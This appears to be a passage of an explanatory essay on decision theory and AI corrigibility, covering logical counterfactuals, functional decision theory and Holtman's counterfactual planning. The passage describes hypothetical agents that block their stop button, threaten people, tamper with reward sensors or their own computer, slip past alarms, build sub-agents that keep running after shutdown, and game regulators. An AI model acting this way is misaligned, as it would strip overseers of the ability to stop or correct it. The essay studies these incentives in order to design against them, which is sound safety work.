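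7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Everything the agent has proved is true. It could also prove "if A = 10 then U = 10", which follows directly from the universe's program, and both conditionals are true because the agent does not take the $10. The counterfactual "if the agent took the $10, it would get nothing" is false. *Decision theory* (Salamon, 2009) quotes an example from Goodman about a piece of butter that somebody ate without ever heating it. By the rule for "if" in logic, "if the butter was heated to 150°F, it melted" is true, and so is "if the butter was heated to 150°F, it did not melt".

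More time to think does not help, because a longer search only makes the agent more likely to find the proof. The example interests Demski and Garrabrant because everything about the situation is known and the right choice is obvious, yet it is unclear how to formalise the reasoning that leads to that choice. They do not expect real machines to fail because they know their own actions.

### Repairs and their failures

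One repair is to have the agent search for any proof that gives a payoff for both options, trying short proofs first, and then take the option with the higher payoff. In the simple universe it then takes the $10, because the correct payoffs can be proved in a few lines. But one can rewrite the universe's program to do the same thing in a way that is harder to predict. This makes the correct proof longer while barely lengthening the misleading one, so the agent may find the misleading one first.

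Another suggestion is that a real agent is never certain what it will do, because its hardware might fail. That uncertainty makes the conditional probabilities defined but not sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent expects going right to be disastrous because it would be malfunctioning if it did, so it keeps going left even though the right path might be good.

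Occasional random exploration gives the agent real experience of each option, as long as it cannot predict when it will explore. But an option can have different results when the agent takes it at random than when it takes it routinely. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. A rare random theft might be treated as an anomaly and go unpunished. If the agent learned that stealing is worthwhile and adopted it as a policy, the interviewer would not hire it.

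The "chicken rule" keeps the agent from knowing what it will do. If the agent proves that it will not take an option, it takes that option at once. In the five-and-ten problem, S and the universe's program together imply that the agent will not take the $10, so an agent that proved S would have to take the $10. As long as its proof system is consistent, it cannot prove S.

Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, shows how this rule can fail. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying put. The agent assigns probabilities and is certain of whatever it has proved. In this version, the chicken rule makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of 0. Otherwise, it takes the option with the higher expected payoff. A troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses only because of the chicken rule. The agent can reason as follows.

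1. Suppose I have a proof that crossing leads to −10, and I cross anyway.
2. I am certain of what I have proved, so I did not cross because crossing looked better.
3. I must therefore have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and I get −10.
4. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.
5. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

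The agent therefore stays where it is, although it seems it could have crossed and collected 10. Some caution would be reasonable, since the agent cannot rule out that its logic is inconsistent. But its refusal does not depend on how likely it thinks an inconsistency is, and it would refuse even if it would lose only 0.000001 in the explosion. Random exploration does not solve the problem if the troll also punishes exploratory crossings. Demski describes a learning agent that might cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop crossing.

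A reader of the post thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses only after proving that crossing is safe has proved its own consistency, which a consistent system cannot do. Demski replied that a chess player should not reject a move on the grounds that only a mad player would make it, since the player can tell whether a move is mad only after working out what it leads to. The argument does not apply to agents that learn from rewards without proving anything. If such an agent starts out expecting the bridge to be safe, it crosses and keeps crossing.

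Everything follows from a contradiction, but Garrabrant suggested that the genuine consequences of a false supposition might have shorter proofs than the spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe where one action pays 5 and the other pays 10 if ordinary arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. In that universe, a statement that no one would intuitively call a consequence of the supposition can still pass the proof-length test.

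### Supposing that a function had a different output

These failures have led some researchers to look for a theory of logical counterfactuals, which are suppositions that a computation returns an output it provably does not return. The best-known decision theory that depends on them is functional decision theory (FDT), from Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An FDT agent regards its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results.

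The opening example in "Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality" is a game between an agent and her psychological twin, who reasons exactly as she does in a separate room. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist defects, because her choice cannot affect her twin's and defecting pays $1,000 more either way. Her twin does the same, and both get $1,000. An agent who follows functional decision theory reasons that her twin will reach the same conclusion she does, so she cooperates and gets $1,000,000.

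One can write the example as a structural causal model, where Output is the result of the function that both twins compute:

My choice = Output
Twin's choice = Output.

CDT replaces the first equation, for example with "My choice = cooperate", and leaves the twin's choice unchanged. FDT sets Output to "cooperate", which changes both choices. Yudkowsky and Soares say the choices "subjunctively depend" on the function. They compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the world that both work out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but if the sum came to something else, both displays would be different.

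Someone could carry out the intervention that CDT considers by grabbing the agent's hand and pressing the "cooperate" button with it. FDT considers changing the output of the agent's decision function, which is impossible because a function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. Replacing the agent's program would not change that output, since the twin would still be running the old program.

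FDT differs from EDT, although both recommend cooperating with a twin and taking one box in Newcomb's problem. A predictor has to work out what the agent's function would return, whereas a parasite that makes people fond of cats infects them without doing so. A follower of FDT therefore expects the forecast to vary with her decision but the infection to stay the same, so she takes one box and pets the kitten.

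The theories also differ in a case that the philosopher Derek Parfit devised. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000, payable in the city. The driver can detect lies with 99 percent accuracy, and being left behind is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, followers of both CDT and EDT see nothing to gain by paying, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and they lose $990,000 on average. An agent that will pay loses $10,990 on average, mostly because of the 1 percent chance that the driver wrongly disbelieves the promise.

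FDT recommends paying the driver, even once the agent is safely in the city. It also recommends leaving the $1,000 behind in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. Many people who would pay the driver would take both boxes here, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is inconsistent, because the two problems have the same structure. A causal decision theorist can reply, as in the original Newcomb's problem, that both sacrifices are irrational, even if it is useful to be disposed to make them.

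### Three places to intervene

Salamon set out the choice some years earlier using Pearl's causal diagrams. The do-operator can set any variable in such a diagram, but it does not specify which variable represents the agent's decision. Salamon distinguishes three candidates.

| What the agent imagines changing | Newcomb's problem | Game against a distant copy that cannot examine the agent |
|---|---|---|
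| Its physical action | Takes both boxes | Defects |
| The physical machinery that produces the action | Takes one box | Defects |
| The output of the algorithm it runs | Takes one box | Cooperates |

In Newcomb's problem, changing the agent's machinery changes the forecast, because the predictor scanned that machinery. The change doesn't affect a distant copy, which has its own machinery. Only the last option connects the agent to its copy, and it corresponds to what FDT later adopted. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show that a single kind of diagram can represent EDT, CDT and FDT. These diagrams also include variables for the mechanisms that produce other variables, such as the agent's rule for choosing.

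Drawing the algorithm's output as a variable raises the question of what that variable represents. A critic in the discussion of Salamon's post compared "Platonic computation" to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released. The critic argued that we can compare the physical processes in two heads directly, without an abstract object that governs both, and added that there may be no way to tell whether two programs compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether such abstract objects exist, but an agent that follows FDT still has to judge which parts of the world depend on its function. This is easy for an exact copy. Demski and Garrabrant expect an agent's "control" over a similar agent to fall off quickly as the resemblance weakens, and they ask how this would work.

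The answer can depend on details that a short description of the problem leaves out. Another reader imagined a predictor that only checks whether the dot on a person's forehead is red or blue. Red dots happen to be correlated with a brain fault that makes people take one box. This predictor could have a perfect record, but its forecast does not depend on anybody's reasoning, so FDT would recommend taking both boxes.

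### Suppositions that are provably false

Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of impossible suppositions. If a function returns "cooperate" for a given input, there is no possible world in which it returns "defect" for that input. The closest-world theories of Stalnaker and Lewis do not help. On Lewis's account, every counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause is true, which gives an agent no guidance.

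The problem remains when the agent instead imagines using a different function, which is at least possible. The predictor examined the agent's actual function, so for the forecast to match the imagined choice, the agent must also imagine that the predictor's model of the actual function gives a different answer, which is impossible.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is technical, not philosophical. They argue that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an open conjecture were false, even though that supposition may turn out to be contradictory. They add that FDT only needs answers to narrow questions, such as how a forecast would change if the agent's function returned a different output, and that people are fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them and at taking that into account.

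The comparison with mathematicians helps an agent that has not yet worked out its own decision. It helps less in the five-and-ten problem, where the agent can prove what it will do, because mathematicians stop treating a conjecture's falsehood as possible once they find a proof. People's success at this kind of reasoning is evidence that some workable method exists, but it does not show what the method is. FDT therefore currently specifies what an agent that follows it should imagine changing, but not how to calculate the result in general.

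In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski (2021) suggests giving up the search for one correct procedure. Probability theory gives rules for keeping beliefs coherent but doesn't specify which beliefs to start with, and a theory of counterfactuals might work the same way. One such rule is that if an agent believes "if I did B, A would happen" and then does B, A must happen, so the agent can test a counterfactual about an option by taking that option.

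On its own, this rule permits a belief that experience can never correct. Suppose one box holds $1, and a second, closed box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only the closed box. An agent takes only the closed box, gets $10, and believes it would have got $11 by taking both. It never sees what happens when it takes both, so it can keep this belief however often it plays. Demski regards this as a failure to learn, but a causal decision theorist would say the belief is true.

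Demski also argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, someone can offer it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. This would favour EDT, but an agent that conditions on its options fails at the troll's bridge. Demski therefore proposes that the two kinds of expectation should match in situations that really arise, but that the agent should not calculate one from the other. At the bridge, an agent that had proved that crossing leads to −10 could still counterfactually expect to gain 10 by crossing. It would then cross for an ordinary reason, and the troll would leave it alone. Step 2 of the argument therefore fails, so the agent never finds the proof and its two expectations agree.

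In 2021 Demski had not constructed a theory with these properties. The argument from bets is also in dispute. MIRI (2021), the research institute where Demski worked, called Alex Mennen's critique of a core argument thoughtful. In the discussion of the post, a researcher in infra-Bayesianism asked for a case in which an agent would do badly because it ignored logic. Demski could not offer one, and accepted that such agents might cross the bridge without trouble. The remaining motive for the theory is to understand how an agent that reasons logically should choose.

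### Whether counterfactuals belong to the world or to the model

A more radical view is that agents construct counterfactuals for their own purposes, so no fact in the world makes one set correct. *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* uses a resistor to support a related view about causes. An engineer with a current source says that the current through the resistor causes the voltage across it, while an engineer with a voltage source would say the reverse. The physics of the resistor is the same in both cases, but doubling its resistance would double the voltage if the current is fixed and halve the current if the voltage is fixed. One can reply that the two circuits are different, so the counterfactuals differ because of something in the world outside the resistor.

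If agents do construct counterfactuals, there must still be a standard by which some constructions are better than others. The natural one is usefulness, since an agent that expected the world to explode whenever it spoke would do badly. But this judgment is itself counterfactual, because it compares what would happen to agents that think in different ways. An agent that uses its own idea of what is possible to make this comparison will tend to approve of that idea. Defenders of the view accept this circularity and hope that experience can correct the agent's starting point, while critics object that one can defend almost anything with a circular argument.

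Other critics see little mystery in counterfactuals, because a model that predicts results from inputs also works for inputs that never occur, and an agent that knows too much about itself can use a simpler model that omits some of this knowledge. Deciding what to omit is difficult. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that ignores its knowledge of its own choice but keeps the link between choice and forecast will take one box, while an agent that also ignores the link will take both. Demski and Garrabrant also think that calling counterfactuals subjective does not answer the main question, because intelligent agents somehow make decisions and nobody has fully described how.

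### Why the door causes no such trouble

The planner in the corridor also supposes something it knows to be false when it calculates the value of an open door. But its model contains positions, moves and a door, not the planner itself. The supposition that θ is 1 conflicts with the state of the actual door, but the MDP for θ = 1 is consistent, so the planner can calculate the value of −1 in the ordinary way. Koen Holtman's planners, which deliberately plan in a world they know to be different from the actual one, benefit from the same separation between planner and model.

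Demski and Garrabrant point out that people who set up decision problems usually have this advantage. They describe a problem with a place for the agent, then try different agents there. Most of the difficulty is in dividing the world into an agent and everything else, and an agent inside the world cannot take that division for granted.

The door would cause similar trouble if the model had to include the robot's program. Suppose a caretaker dislikes robots that bang on doors, reads each robot's program, and leaves the door open only for robots that would never try it. The door can be open, or the robot's policy can be to go through it, but not both. The robot therefore cannot get the −1 that a Counterfactual MDP gives the open door, and the best it can get is −2.71, by going round. Or suppose the robot can ask its user to open the door, and decides by searching for proofs about its own program,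 with asking as the default. It could then prove that if it asks, the door stays shut, and so never ask.

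## Planning on purpose in a world known to be different

A Counterfactual MDP gives a value to a world where a door is open so that somebody can decide whether to open it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) instead describes an agent that learns a model of the real world but plans with a version that its designer has made false in one chosen respect. The agent finds the best action for that false world and performs it in the real one. Holtman calls this counterfactual planning and proposes it as a safety measure for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at general problem solving.

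Holtman is concerned with goals that people have specified slightly wrongly. A powerful agent might achieve such a goal perfectly and still do great damage, so its owners need to be able to stop it or correct the goal. But an agent with an accurate model may find that being stopped or corrected would interfere with its current goal, which gives it a reason to resist. Having the agent plan with a suitably false model can remove that reason.

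### Two diagrams

Holtman introduces the notation with a game in which a player throws a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. The diagram has a node for each die and one for the total, with arrows from the dice to the total. Above each node stands the rule that produces its value. To construct a counterfactual world, one copies the diagram and changes part of it, in this case by giving the red die a six on every face. If S_f is the total in the original game and S_c the total in the changed one, then

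P(S_c > S_f) = 5/6,

because the new total is higher unless the ordinary red die also shows a six.

This answer depends on the green die landing the same way in both worlds. If somebody threw it separately in each, the probability would be 160/216, or about 74 percent. The two diagrams do not determine how a throw in one world corresponds to a throw in the other, just as a transition function does not determine how a past episode would have gone. A planner can ignore this because it only needs averages within a single world. The average total is 7 in the original game and 9.5 in the changed one, however the throws correspond.

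An agent also needs two diagrams. The learning world diagram shows the agent in its real surroundings, where it acts, observes the result and adds it to a record. A learning program uses the record to estimate the real transition function. The planning world diagram starts from the present state, follows the estimated transition function and adds rewards. The best policy in the planning world determines the agent's next action in the learning world, and the agent then builds a new planning world for the next step. The agent is an ordinary planner if its planning world is the best available forecast, and a counterfactual planner if the designer changes the planning world to differ from that forecast.

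One of Holtman's simplest changes is to end the planning world after N steps, although the real agent goes on acting. Such an agent never develops new capabilities that would take more than N steps to yield a net benefit, which makes its plans easier to oversee. It can also miss worthwhile plans. In the four-square corridor with the door shut, going round takes three steps. A robot that plans three steps ahead expects −2.71 whether it goes round or stays at the charging station, so it has no reason to set off. If it plans four steps ahead, it expects −3.44 from staying, which is worse than going round, so it leaves.

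### The stop button

Suppose a robot makes paperclips and earns 1 for every step it works, with a discount factor of 0.9, so that it earns 10 in total if nobody interferes. It has a stop button, which somebody will press after the first step with probability q. The robot can spend the first step blocking access to the button, which earns nothing but lets it work undisturbed afterwards. With an accurate model, the two options are worth

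work: 1 + 9(1 − q) = 10 − 9q
block the button: 9.

The robot should block the button if q is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. It doesn't need a goal of survival to do this, since a stopped robot makes no paperclips. *The Law of Stop* (2026), an article on the regulation of AI agents, cites theorems showing that patience, which helps make an agent useful, can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button. The same is true in this example, where raising the discount factor to 0.99 makes the robot more patient and lowers the threshold for q to about 1 percent.

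Holtman's design adds a variable to the learning world that records whether the agent is in "go" or "stop" mode. Pressing the button switches the mode to "stop", and from then on the agent does nothing. The planning world leaves this variable out, so the agent may correctly predict that somebody will press the button, but in the planning world it can keep working afterwards. Working is therefore worth 10 there and blocking the button is worth 9, whatever q is. The real robot therefore works instead of blocking the button, and stops when somebody presses it.

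A reader asked Holtman online how this differs from installing an off switch and not telling the AI about it. Holtman answered that a curious agent would eventually discover a hidden switch, and safety would depend on what the agent did next. The counterfactual planner can know all about its button, because learning more about the environment does not add the missing variable to its planning world.

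Two automatic stops use the same mode variable. One halts the agent after a fixed number of steps, in case its overseers can no longer act. The other halts it if the expected total reward in the planning world exceeds a limit. Holtman treats this total as a measure of the agent's power, and the limit is meant to stop an agent whose abilities suddenly grow faster than people can respond.

The design removes only the direct incentive to protect the button. The agent might still plan to threaten people until they help it make paperclips. It may block the button first if it predicts that people are more likely to give in when they cannot reach it. Holtman wants overseers to watch for this and press the button before the agent can block it. If the agent predicts that the overseers will always succeed, the plan is no longer attractive. If the plan looks extremely promising, the limit on expected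 reward may stop the agent before it begins. Holtman accepts that the agent can be unsafe in cases between these two.

The robot might also build a second machine to help it. A stop button on the helper would serve no purpose in the planning world, so the robot would probably not include one, and the helper would keep running after the robot stopped. Holtman describes the general problem of stopping such sub-agents as unsolved.

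### An input terminal and an oracle

Owners may want to correct an agent's goal without switching the agent off. Suppose the initial reward function counts smiling people, and the owners find the agent handing out drugs that make people smile. They now want to exclude those smiles. In Holtman's design, they can send the agent a new reward function through a terminal.

The terminal is dangerous if the agent plans with an accurate model. In Holtman's example, the agent can make 10 paperclips or use its first step to enter a reward function that gives a reward of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ whatever happens. Fighting for the terminal would be worthwhile even with a 1 percent chance of winning. The safer agent plans in a world where the reward function now in the terminal is used to score every future step. Later changes to the function don't affect the planned rewards, so the agent gains nothing by entering a new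 one or by stopping its owners from doing so. If the owners enter a new function, the agent uses it the next time it plans.

Holtman calls this indifference. An agent is guaranteed to be indifferent to a variable it can influence if the diagram has no path of arrows from the agent's decision through that variable to a reward. Here, the guarantee covers the terminal's signal but not the terminal itself, which the agent might dismantle for metal to make paperclips. Holtman suggests keeping the terminal far from the factory and providing cheaper metal nearby.

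Holtman's earlier agent, described with proofs and simulations in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), behaves in the same way, but its reward function contains an extra balancing term that is harder to interpret. The new design makes the same safety property visible in the diagram.

Counterfactual planning can also improve an oracle, a system that answers questions about the future. Suppose someone asks whether a bank will fail. If the oracle publishes "yes", customers withdraw their money and the bank is certain to fail. If it publishes "no", the bank survives with probability 0.95. An oracle that maximises its chance of being right will answer "yes". In Holtman's planning world, people always see a blank screen instead of the answer. If the bank would survive with probability 0.95 in that world, the oracle answers "no".

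The learning program must predict how people would react to a blank screen, which they never actually see. An earlier design by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke deals with this by occasionally hiding a real answer. Holtman suggests learning from times when people received an answer to some unrelated question, which told them as little as a blank screen would. People who see a blank screen might also consult a second oracle, and the first would then be predicting the effects of the second oracle's answer.

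### A deliberately flawed decision theory

Holtman has described counterfactual planners as using a customised decision theory that is flawed on purpose, because it makes the agent ignore certain facts about its environment. Supporters of causal, evidential and functional decision theory, by contrast, want the agent to use what it knows correctly. The paperclip robot plans as if it would keep working after somebody pressed the button. In Lewis's terms, it gives no weight to the true dependency hypothesis, under which the press would stop it. If somebody is certain to press the button, the robot earns 1 when it could have earned 9, which would be a mistake under all three theories.

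Holtman distinguishes the agent in the planning world from the real agent. Only the planning-world agent maximises the paperclip reward, while the real agent carries out the actions chosen in the planning world. Holtman argues that expecting a sufficiently intelligent agent to notice the mistake and remove the button confuses the two. The real agent could even be given a reward of 1 whenever it does what its policy prescribes, which would make its behaviour perfectly rational. As Holtman says, this trick can make any behaviour rational. It therefore rebuts the claim that the agent is irrational but is no evidence that the agent is safe, which depends on whether the machine keeps working as the diagrams specify.

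Holtman takes a similar approach to the puzzles about agents that reason about their own programs. An agent could learn to predict its own policy from its record of past actions, but none of Holtman's designs uses such predictions in a planning world. The planner therefore has no proof about its own choice that could mislead it, unlike the agent in the five-and-ten problem. The designs avoid Demski and Garrabrant's question of how an agent can reason well about itself, but do not answer it. This is reasonable for an engineer if an agent can be useful without such reasoning.

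Holtman has also said that the question is which values suit a robot butler, not which suit a human being. Anyone who judges an agent's conduct by its consequences still has to choose the world in which to evaluate them. A butler's designer can choose a world where the button does not matter.

### The cost of a false model

The corridor example shows how a false model can lead to a worse result. The robot chooses its policy for one door but gets the result of using it with another.

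| Real door | Door in the planning world | Result | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Shut | −2.71 | −1 |
| Shut | Open | −10 | −2.71 |

A robot that plans as if an open door were shut takes an unnecessary detour and loses 1.71, while one that plans as if a shut door were open pushes forever and loses 7.29. Experience does not help the second robot, because the designer's change opens the door again in each new planning world, even if the robot records every failed push.

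The losses differ because going round works whether or not the door is open, while pushing works only if it is open. A change that hides an opportunity therefore often causes a smaller loss than one that invents an opportunity. The stop-button design invents an opportunity, as the imagined open door does, because its planning world lets the agent act at times when the real agent will have stopped.

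Suppose a robot can start either a job that gives a reward of 3 after two steps or one that gives 10 after five steps, and someone will switch it off after three steps. Without discounting, a planner with an accurate model does the short job and gets 3. The counterfactual planner starts the long job and gets nothing. If the long job uses a heater that the robot plans to turn off at the end, the heater stays on. Holtman mentions that a more advanced agent could follow a prepared shutdown policy instead of doing nothing. This would help with the heater if the designers had anticipated the problem, but the robot has no reason to prepare for being stopped.

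Hiding an opportunity can also have side effects. Suppose a designer wants to keep a robot out of a busy room and makes it plan as if the room's open door were shut. The robot might then park right in front of the doorway. This is harmless in the planning world, where nobody can come through, but in the real world somebody could trip over the robot.

People in the planning world can react to the change too. In a simulation Holtman published earlier, the simulated people lacked a working terminal and attacked the agent. The real agent acts partly in response to that predicted conflict, even though real people have a working terminal. Holtman considers making the people in the planning world stronger, so that the agent expects to lose a fight, but warns that this could make an agent with a terminal more dangerous.

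### Changing a learned model

In the corridor example, the designer can shut the door by changing one number. Learned models are rarely that easy to edit. One reader imagined a future AI's model as a huge network of concepts and asked how anyone would find the concept for "I get turned off". The AI might represent it in several places, or reinvent it after someone deleted it.

Holtman's answer is to have a programmer write the overall structure of the planning world by hand, so that the learning program only fills in how the environment responds to actions. To make the stop button work, the designer leaves a connection out of the handwritten part, and nobody has to search the learned part. This works well for changing the agent's own ability to act, but it does not help a designer who wants to change something that only the learned part represents, such as a door.

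Holtman (2021), in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, notes that children can easily pretend that the floor is lava, but that a deep learning model's knowledge that the floor is made of wood is spread over a massive set of numbers. Reliably changing those numbers so that the model represents the floor as lava was still an open research problem.

The handwritten structure works only if the learned model is roughly right. If the model wrongly predicts that pressing the button will blow up the paperclip factory, the agent has a reason to keep the button from being pressed. The model might also learn to predict the robot's movements from the workings of its onboard computer, ignoring the action that the planner is considering. Such a model could fit every past observation, because the computer produced those past actions, but it would be useless for comparing possible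 actions. Holtman expects random exploration and a preference for simple models to prevent this in most cases.

### Keeping the agent as specified

The agent's policy is fixed in the diagrams, but a real agent runs on a computer it might damage. Holtman intends the diagrams as instructions to the builders, who must make sure the policy cannot change.

This is difficult because the reward has to reach the computer somehow. Suppose a sensor counts paperclips and sends the number to the computer, which uses it to determine the reward. The agent could raise its reward by making paperclips, interfering with the sensor, or altering the computer so it registers a higher number. Altering the computer might also destroy the software that makes the stop button work.

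Holtman's first defence caps the reward for each step, so tampering can gain at most some total B. The second surrounds the sensor and the computer with alarms and subtracts 200B from the reward if one goes off. Even if the agent has a 99 percent chance of avoiding the alarms, the expected penalty is 2B, which is more than it could gain by tampering.

Holtman also proposes a trap for an agent that finds a way past the alarms. A special button gives a higher reward than B, and its alarm carries a lower penalty than the others, so such an agent should go there first. Pressing the button stops the real agent, but the planning world leaves out this consequence, so the agent has no reason to avoid the trap. The false model is useful because it leads the agent to reveal a weakness in its safeguards.

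All of these defences rely on an accurate learned model of sensors, alarms and penalties. Holtman argues from the structure of the diagrams and does not claim that any technique can eliminate the risk, and so recommends several independent safeguards and layers of human oversight.

### Criticism and later work

Critics of one of Holtman's earlier designs doubted that a formal result about a button showed much about corrigibility, an agent's readiness to let people stop or correct it. They pointed out that a binary signal is the same whether a person presses the button or a rock falls on it. Holtman accepted this and preferred an agent that stops in both cases, because a program for telling them apart might fail in an emergency. The critics' broader doubt also applies to counterfactual planning, because an agent that is indifferent to a signal may still manipulate people for other reasons.

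The proposal has attracted little discussion. *Counterfactual Planning* (Holtman, 2021), a series of five posts on the AI Alignment Forum, drew 26 comments, 20 of them on the post about the history of corrigibility. In a follow-up, Holtman extends the idea to regulation. He imagines a company whose AI learns which customers are likely to complain to a regulator and treats only those customers properly. He suggests removing the regulator from the AI's model, or leaving fines out of its reward, so that the AI cannot treat a fine as a price.

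The remedy may equalise treatment by making it equally bad. Suppose proper service costs 5, a complaint leads to a fine of 20, and one customer complains about bad service half the time and another 5 percent of the time. The expected fines for bad service are 10 and 1, so the AI serves only the first customer properly. If it ignores fines, it serves neither properly, because that saves 5 on each. It would also need a reason to provide good service, such as the direct penalty for incorrect treatment that Holtman suggests as another option.

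Other researchers have tried to make agents accept being stopped without giving them a false model. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines "shutdown instructability", a form of corrigibility, and proves that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi) gives the agent separate goals for deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself, with strict priorities among them. Holtman's robot has no such reason to keep its switch accessible. If a box fell in front of the switch, moving it would use a step that could have gone to making paperclips, and would gain nothing in the planning world.

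In an interview with Wilbin, the alignment researcher Max Harms argues that combining corrigibility with another main goal is fragile, because that goal creates drives that work against corrigibility. Holtman's example agent, which blocks the button to make its threats more effective, has such a drive. Harms proposes training an agent whose only goal is corrigibility, though he considers this extremely dangerous too and would prefer to slow the development of more capable AI. He also says effectively nobody works on corrigibility full-time.

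*The Law of Stop* argues that if nothing inside an agent can guarantee that it will stop, regulators should rely on measures outside it. No rule can shorten the time a train needs to brake from a given speed, but a speed limit can keep that time short enough. For AI agents, the article recommends restricting in advance what they can do and adding external safeguards that work without their cooperation.
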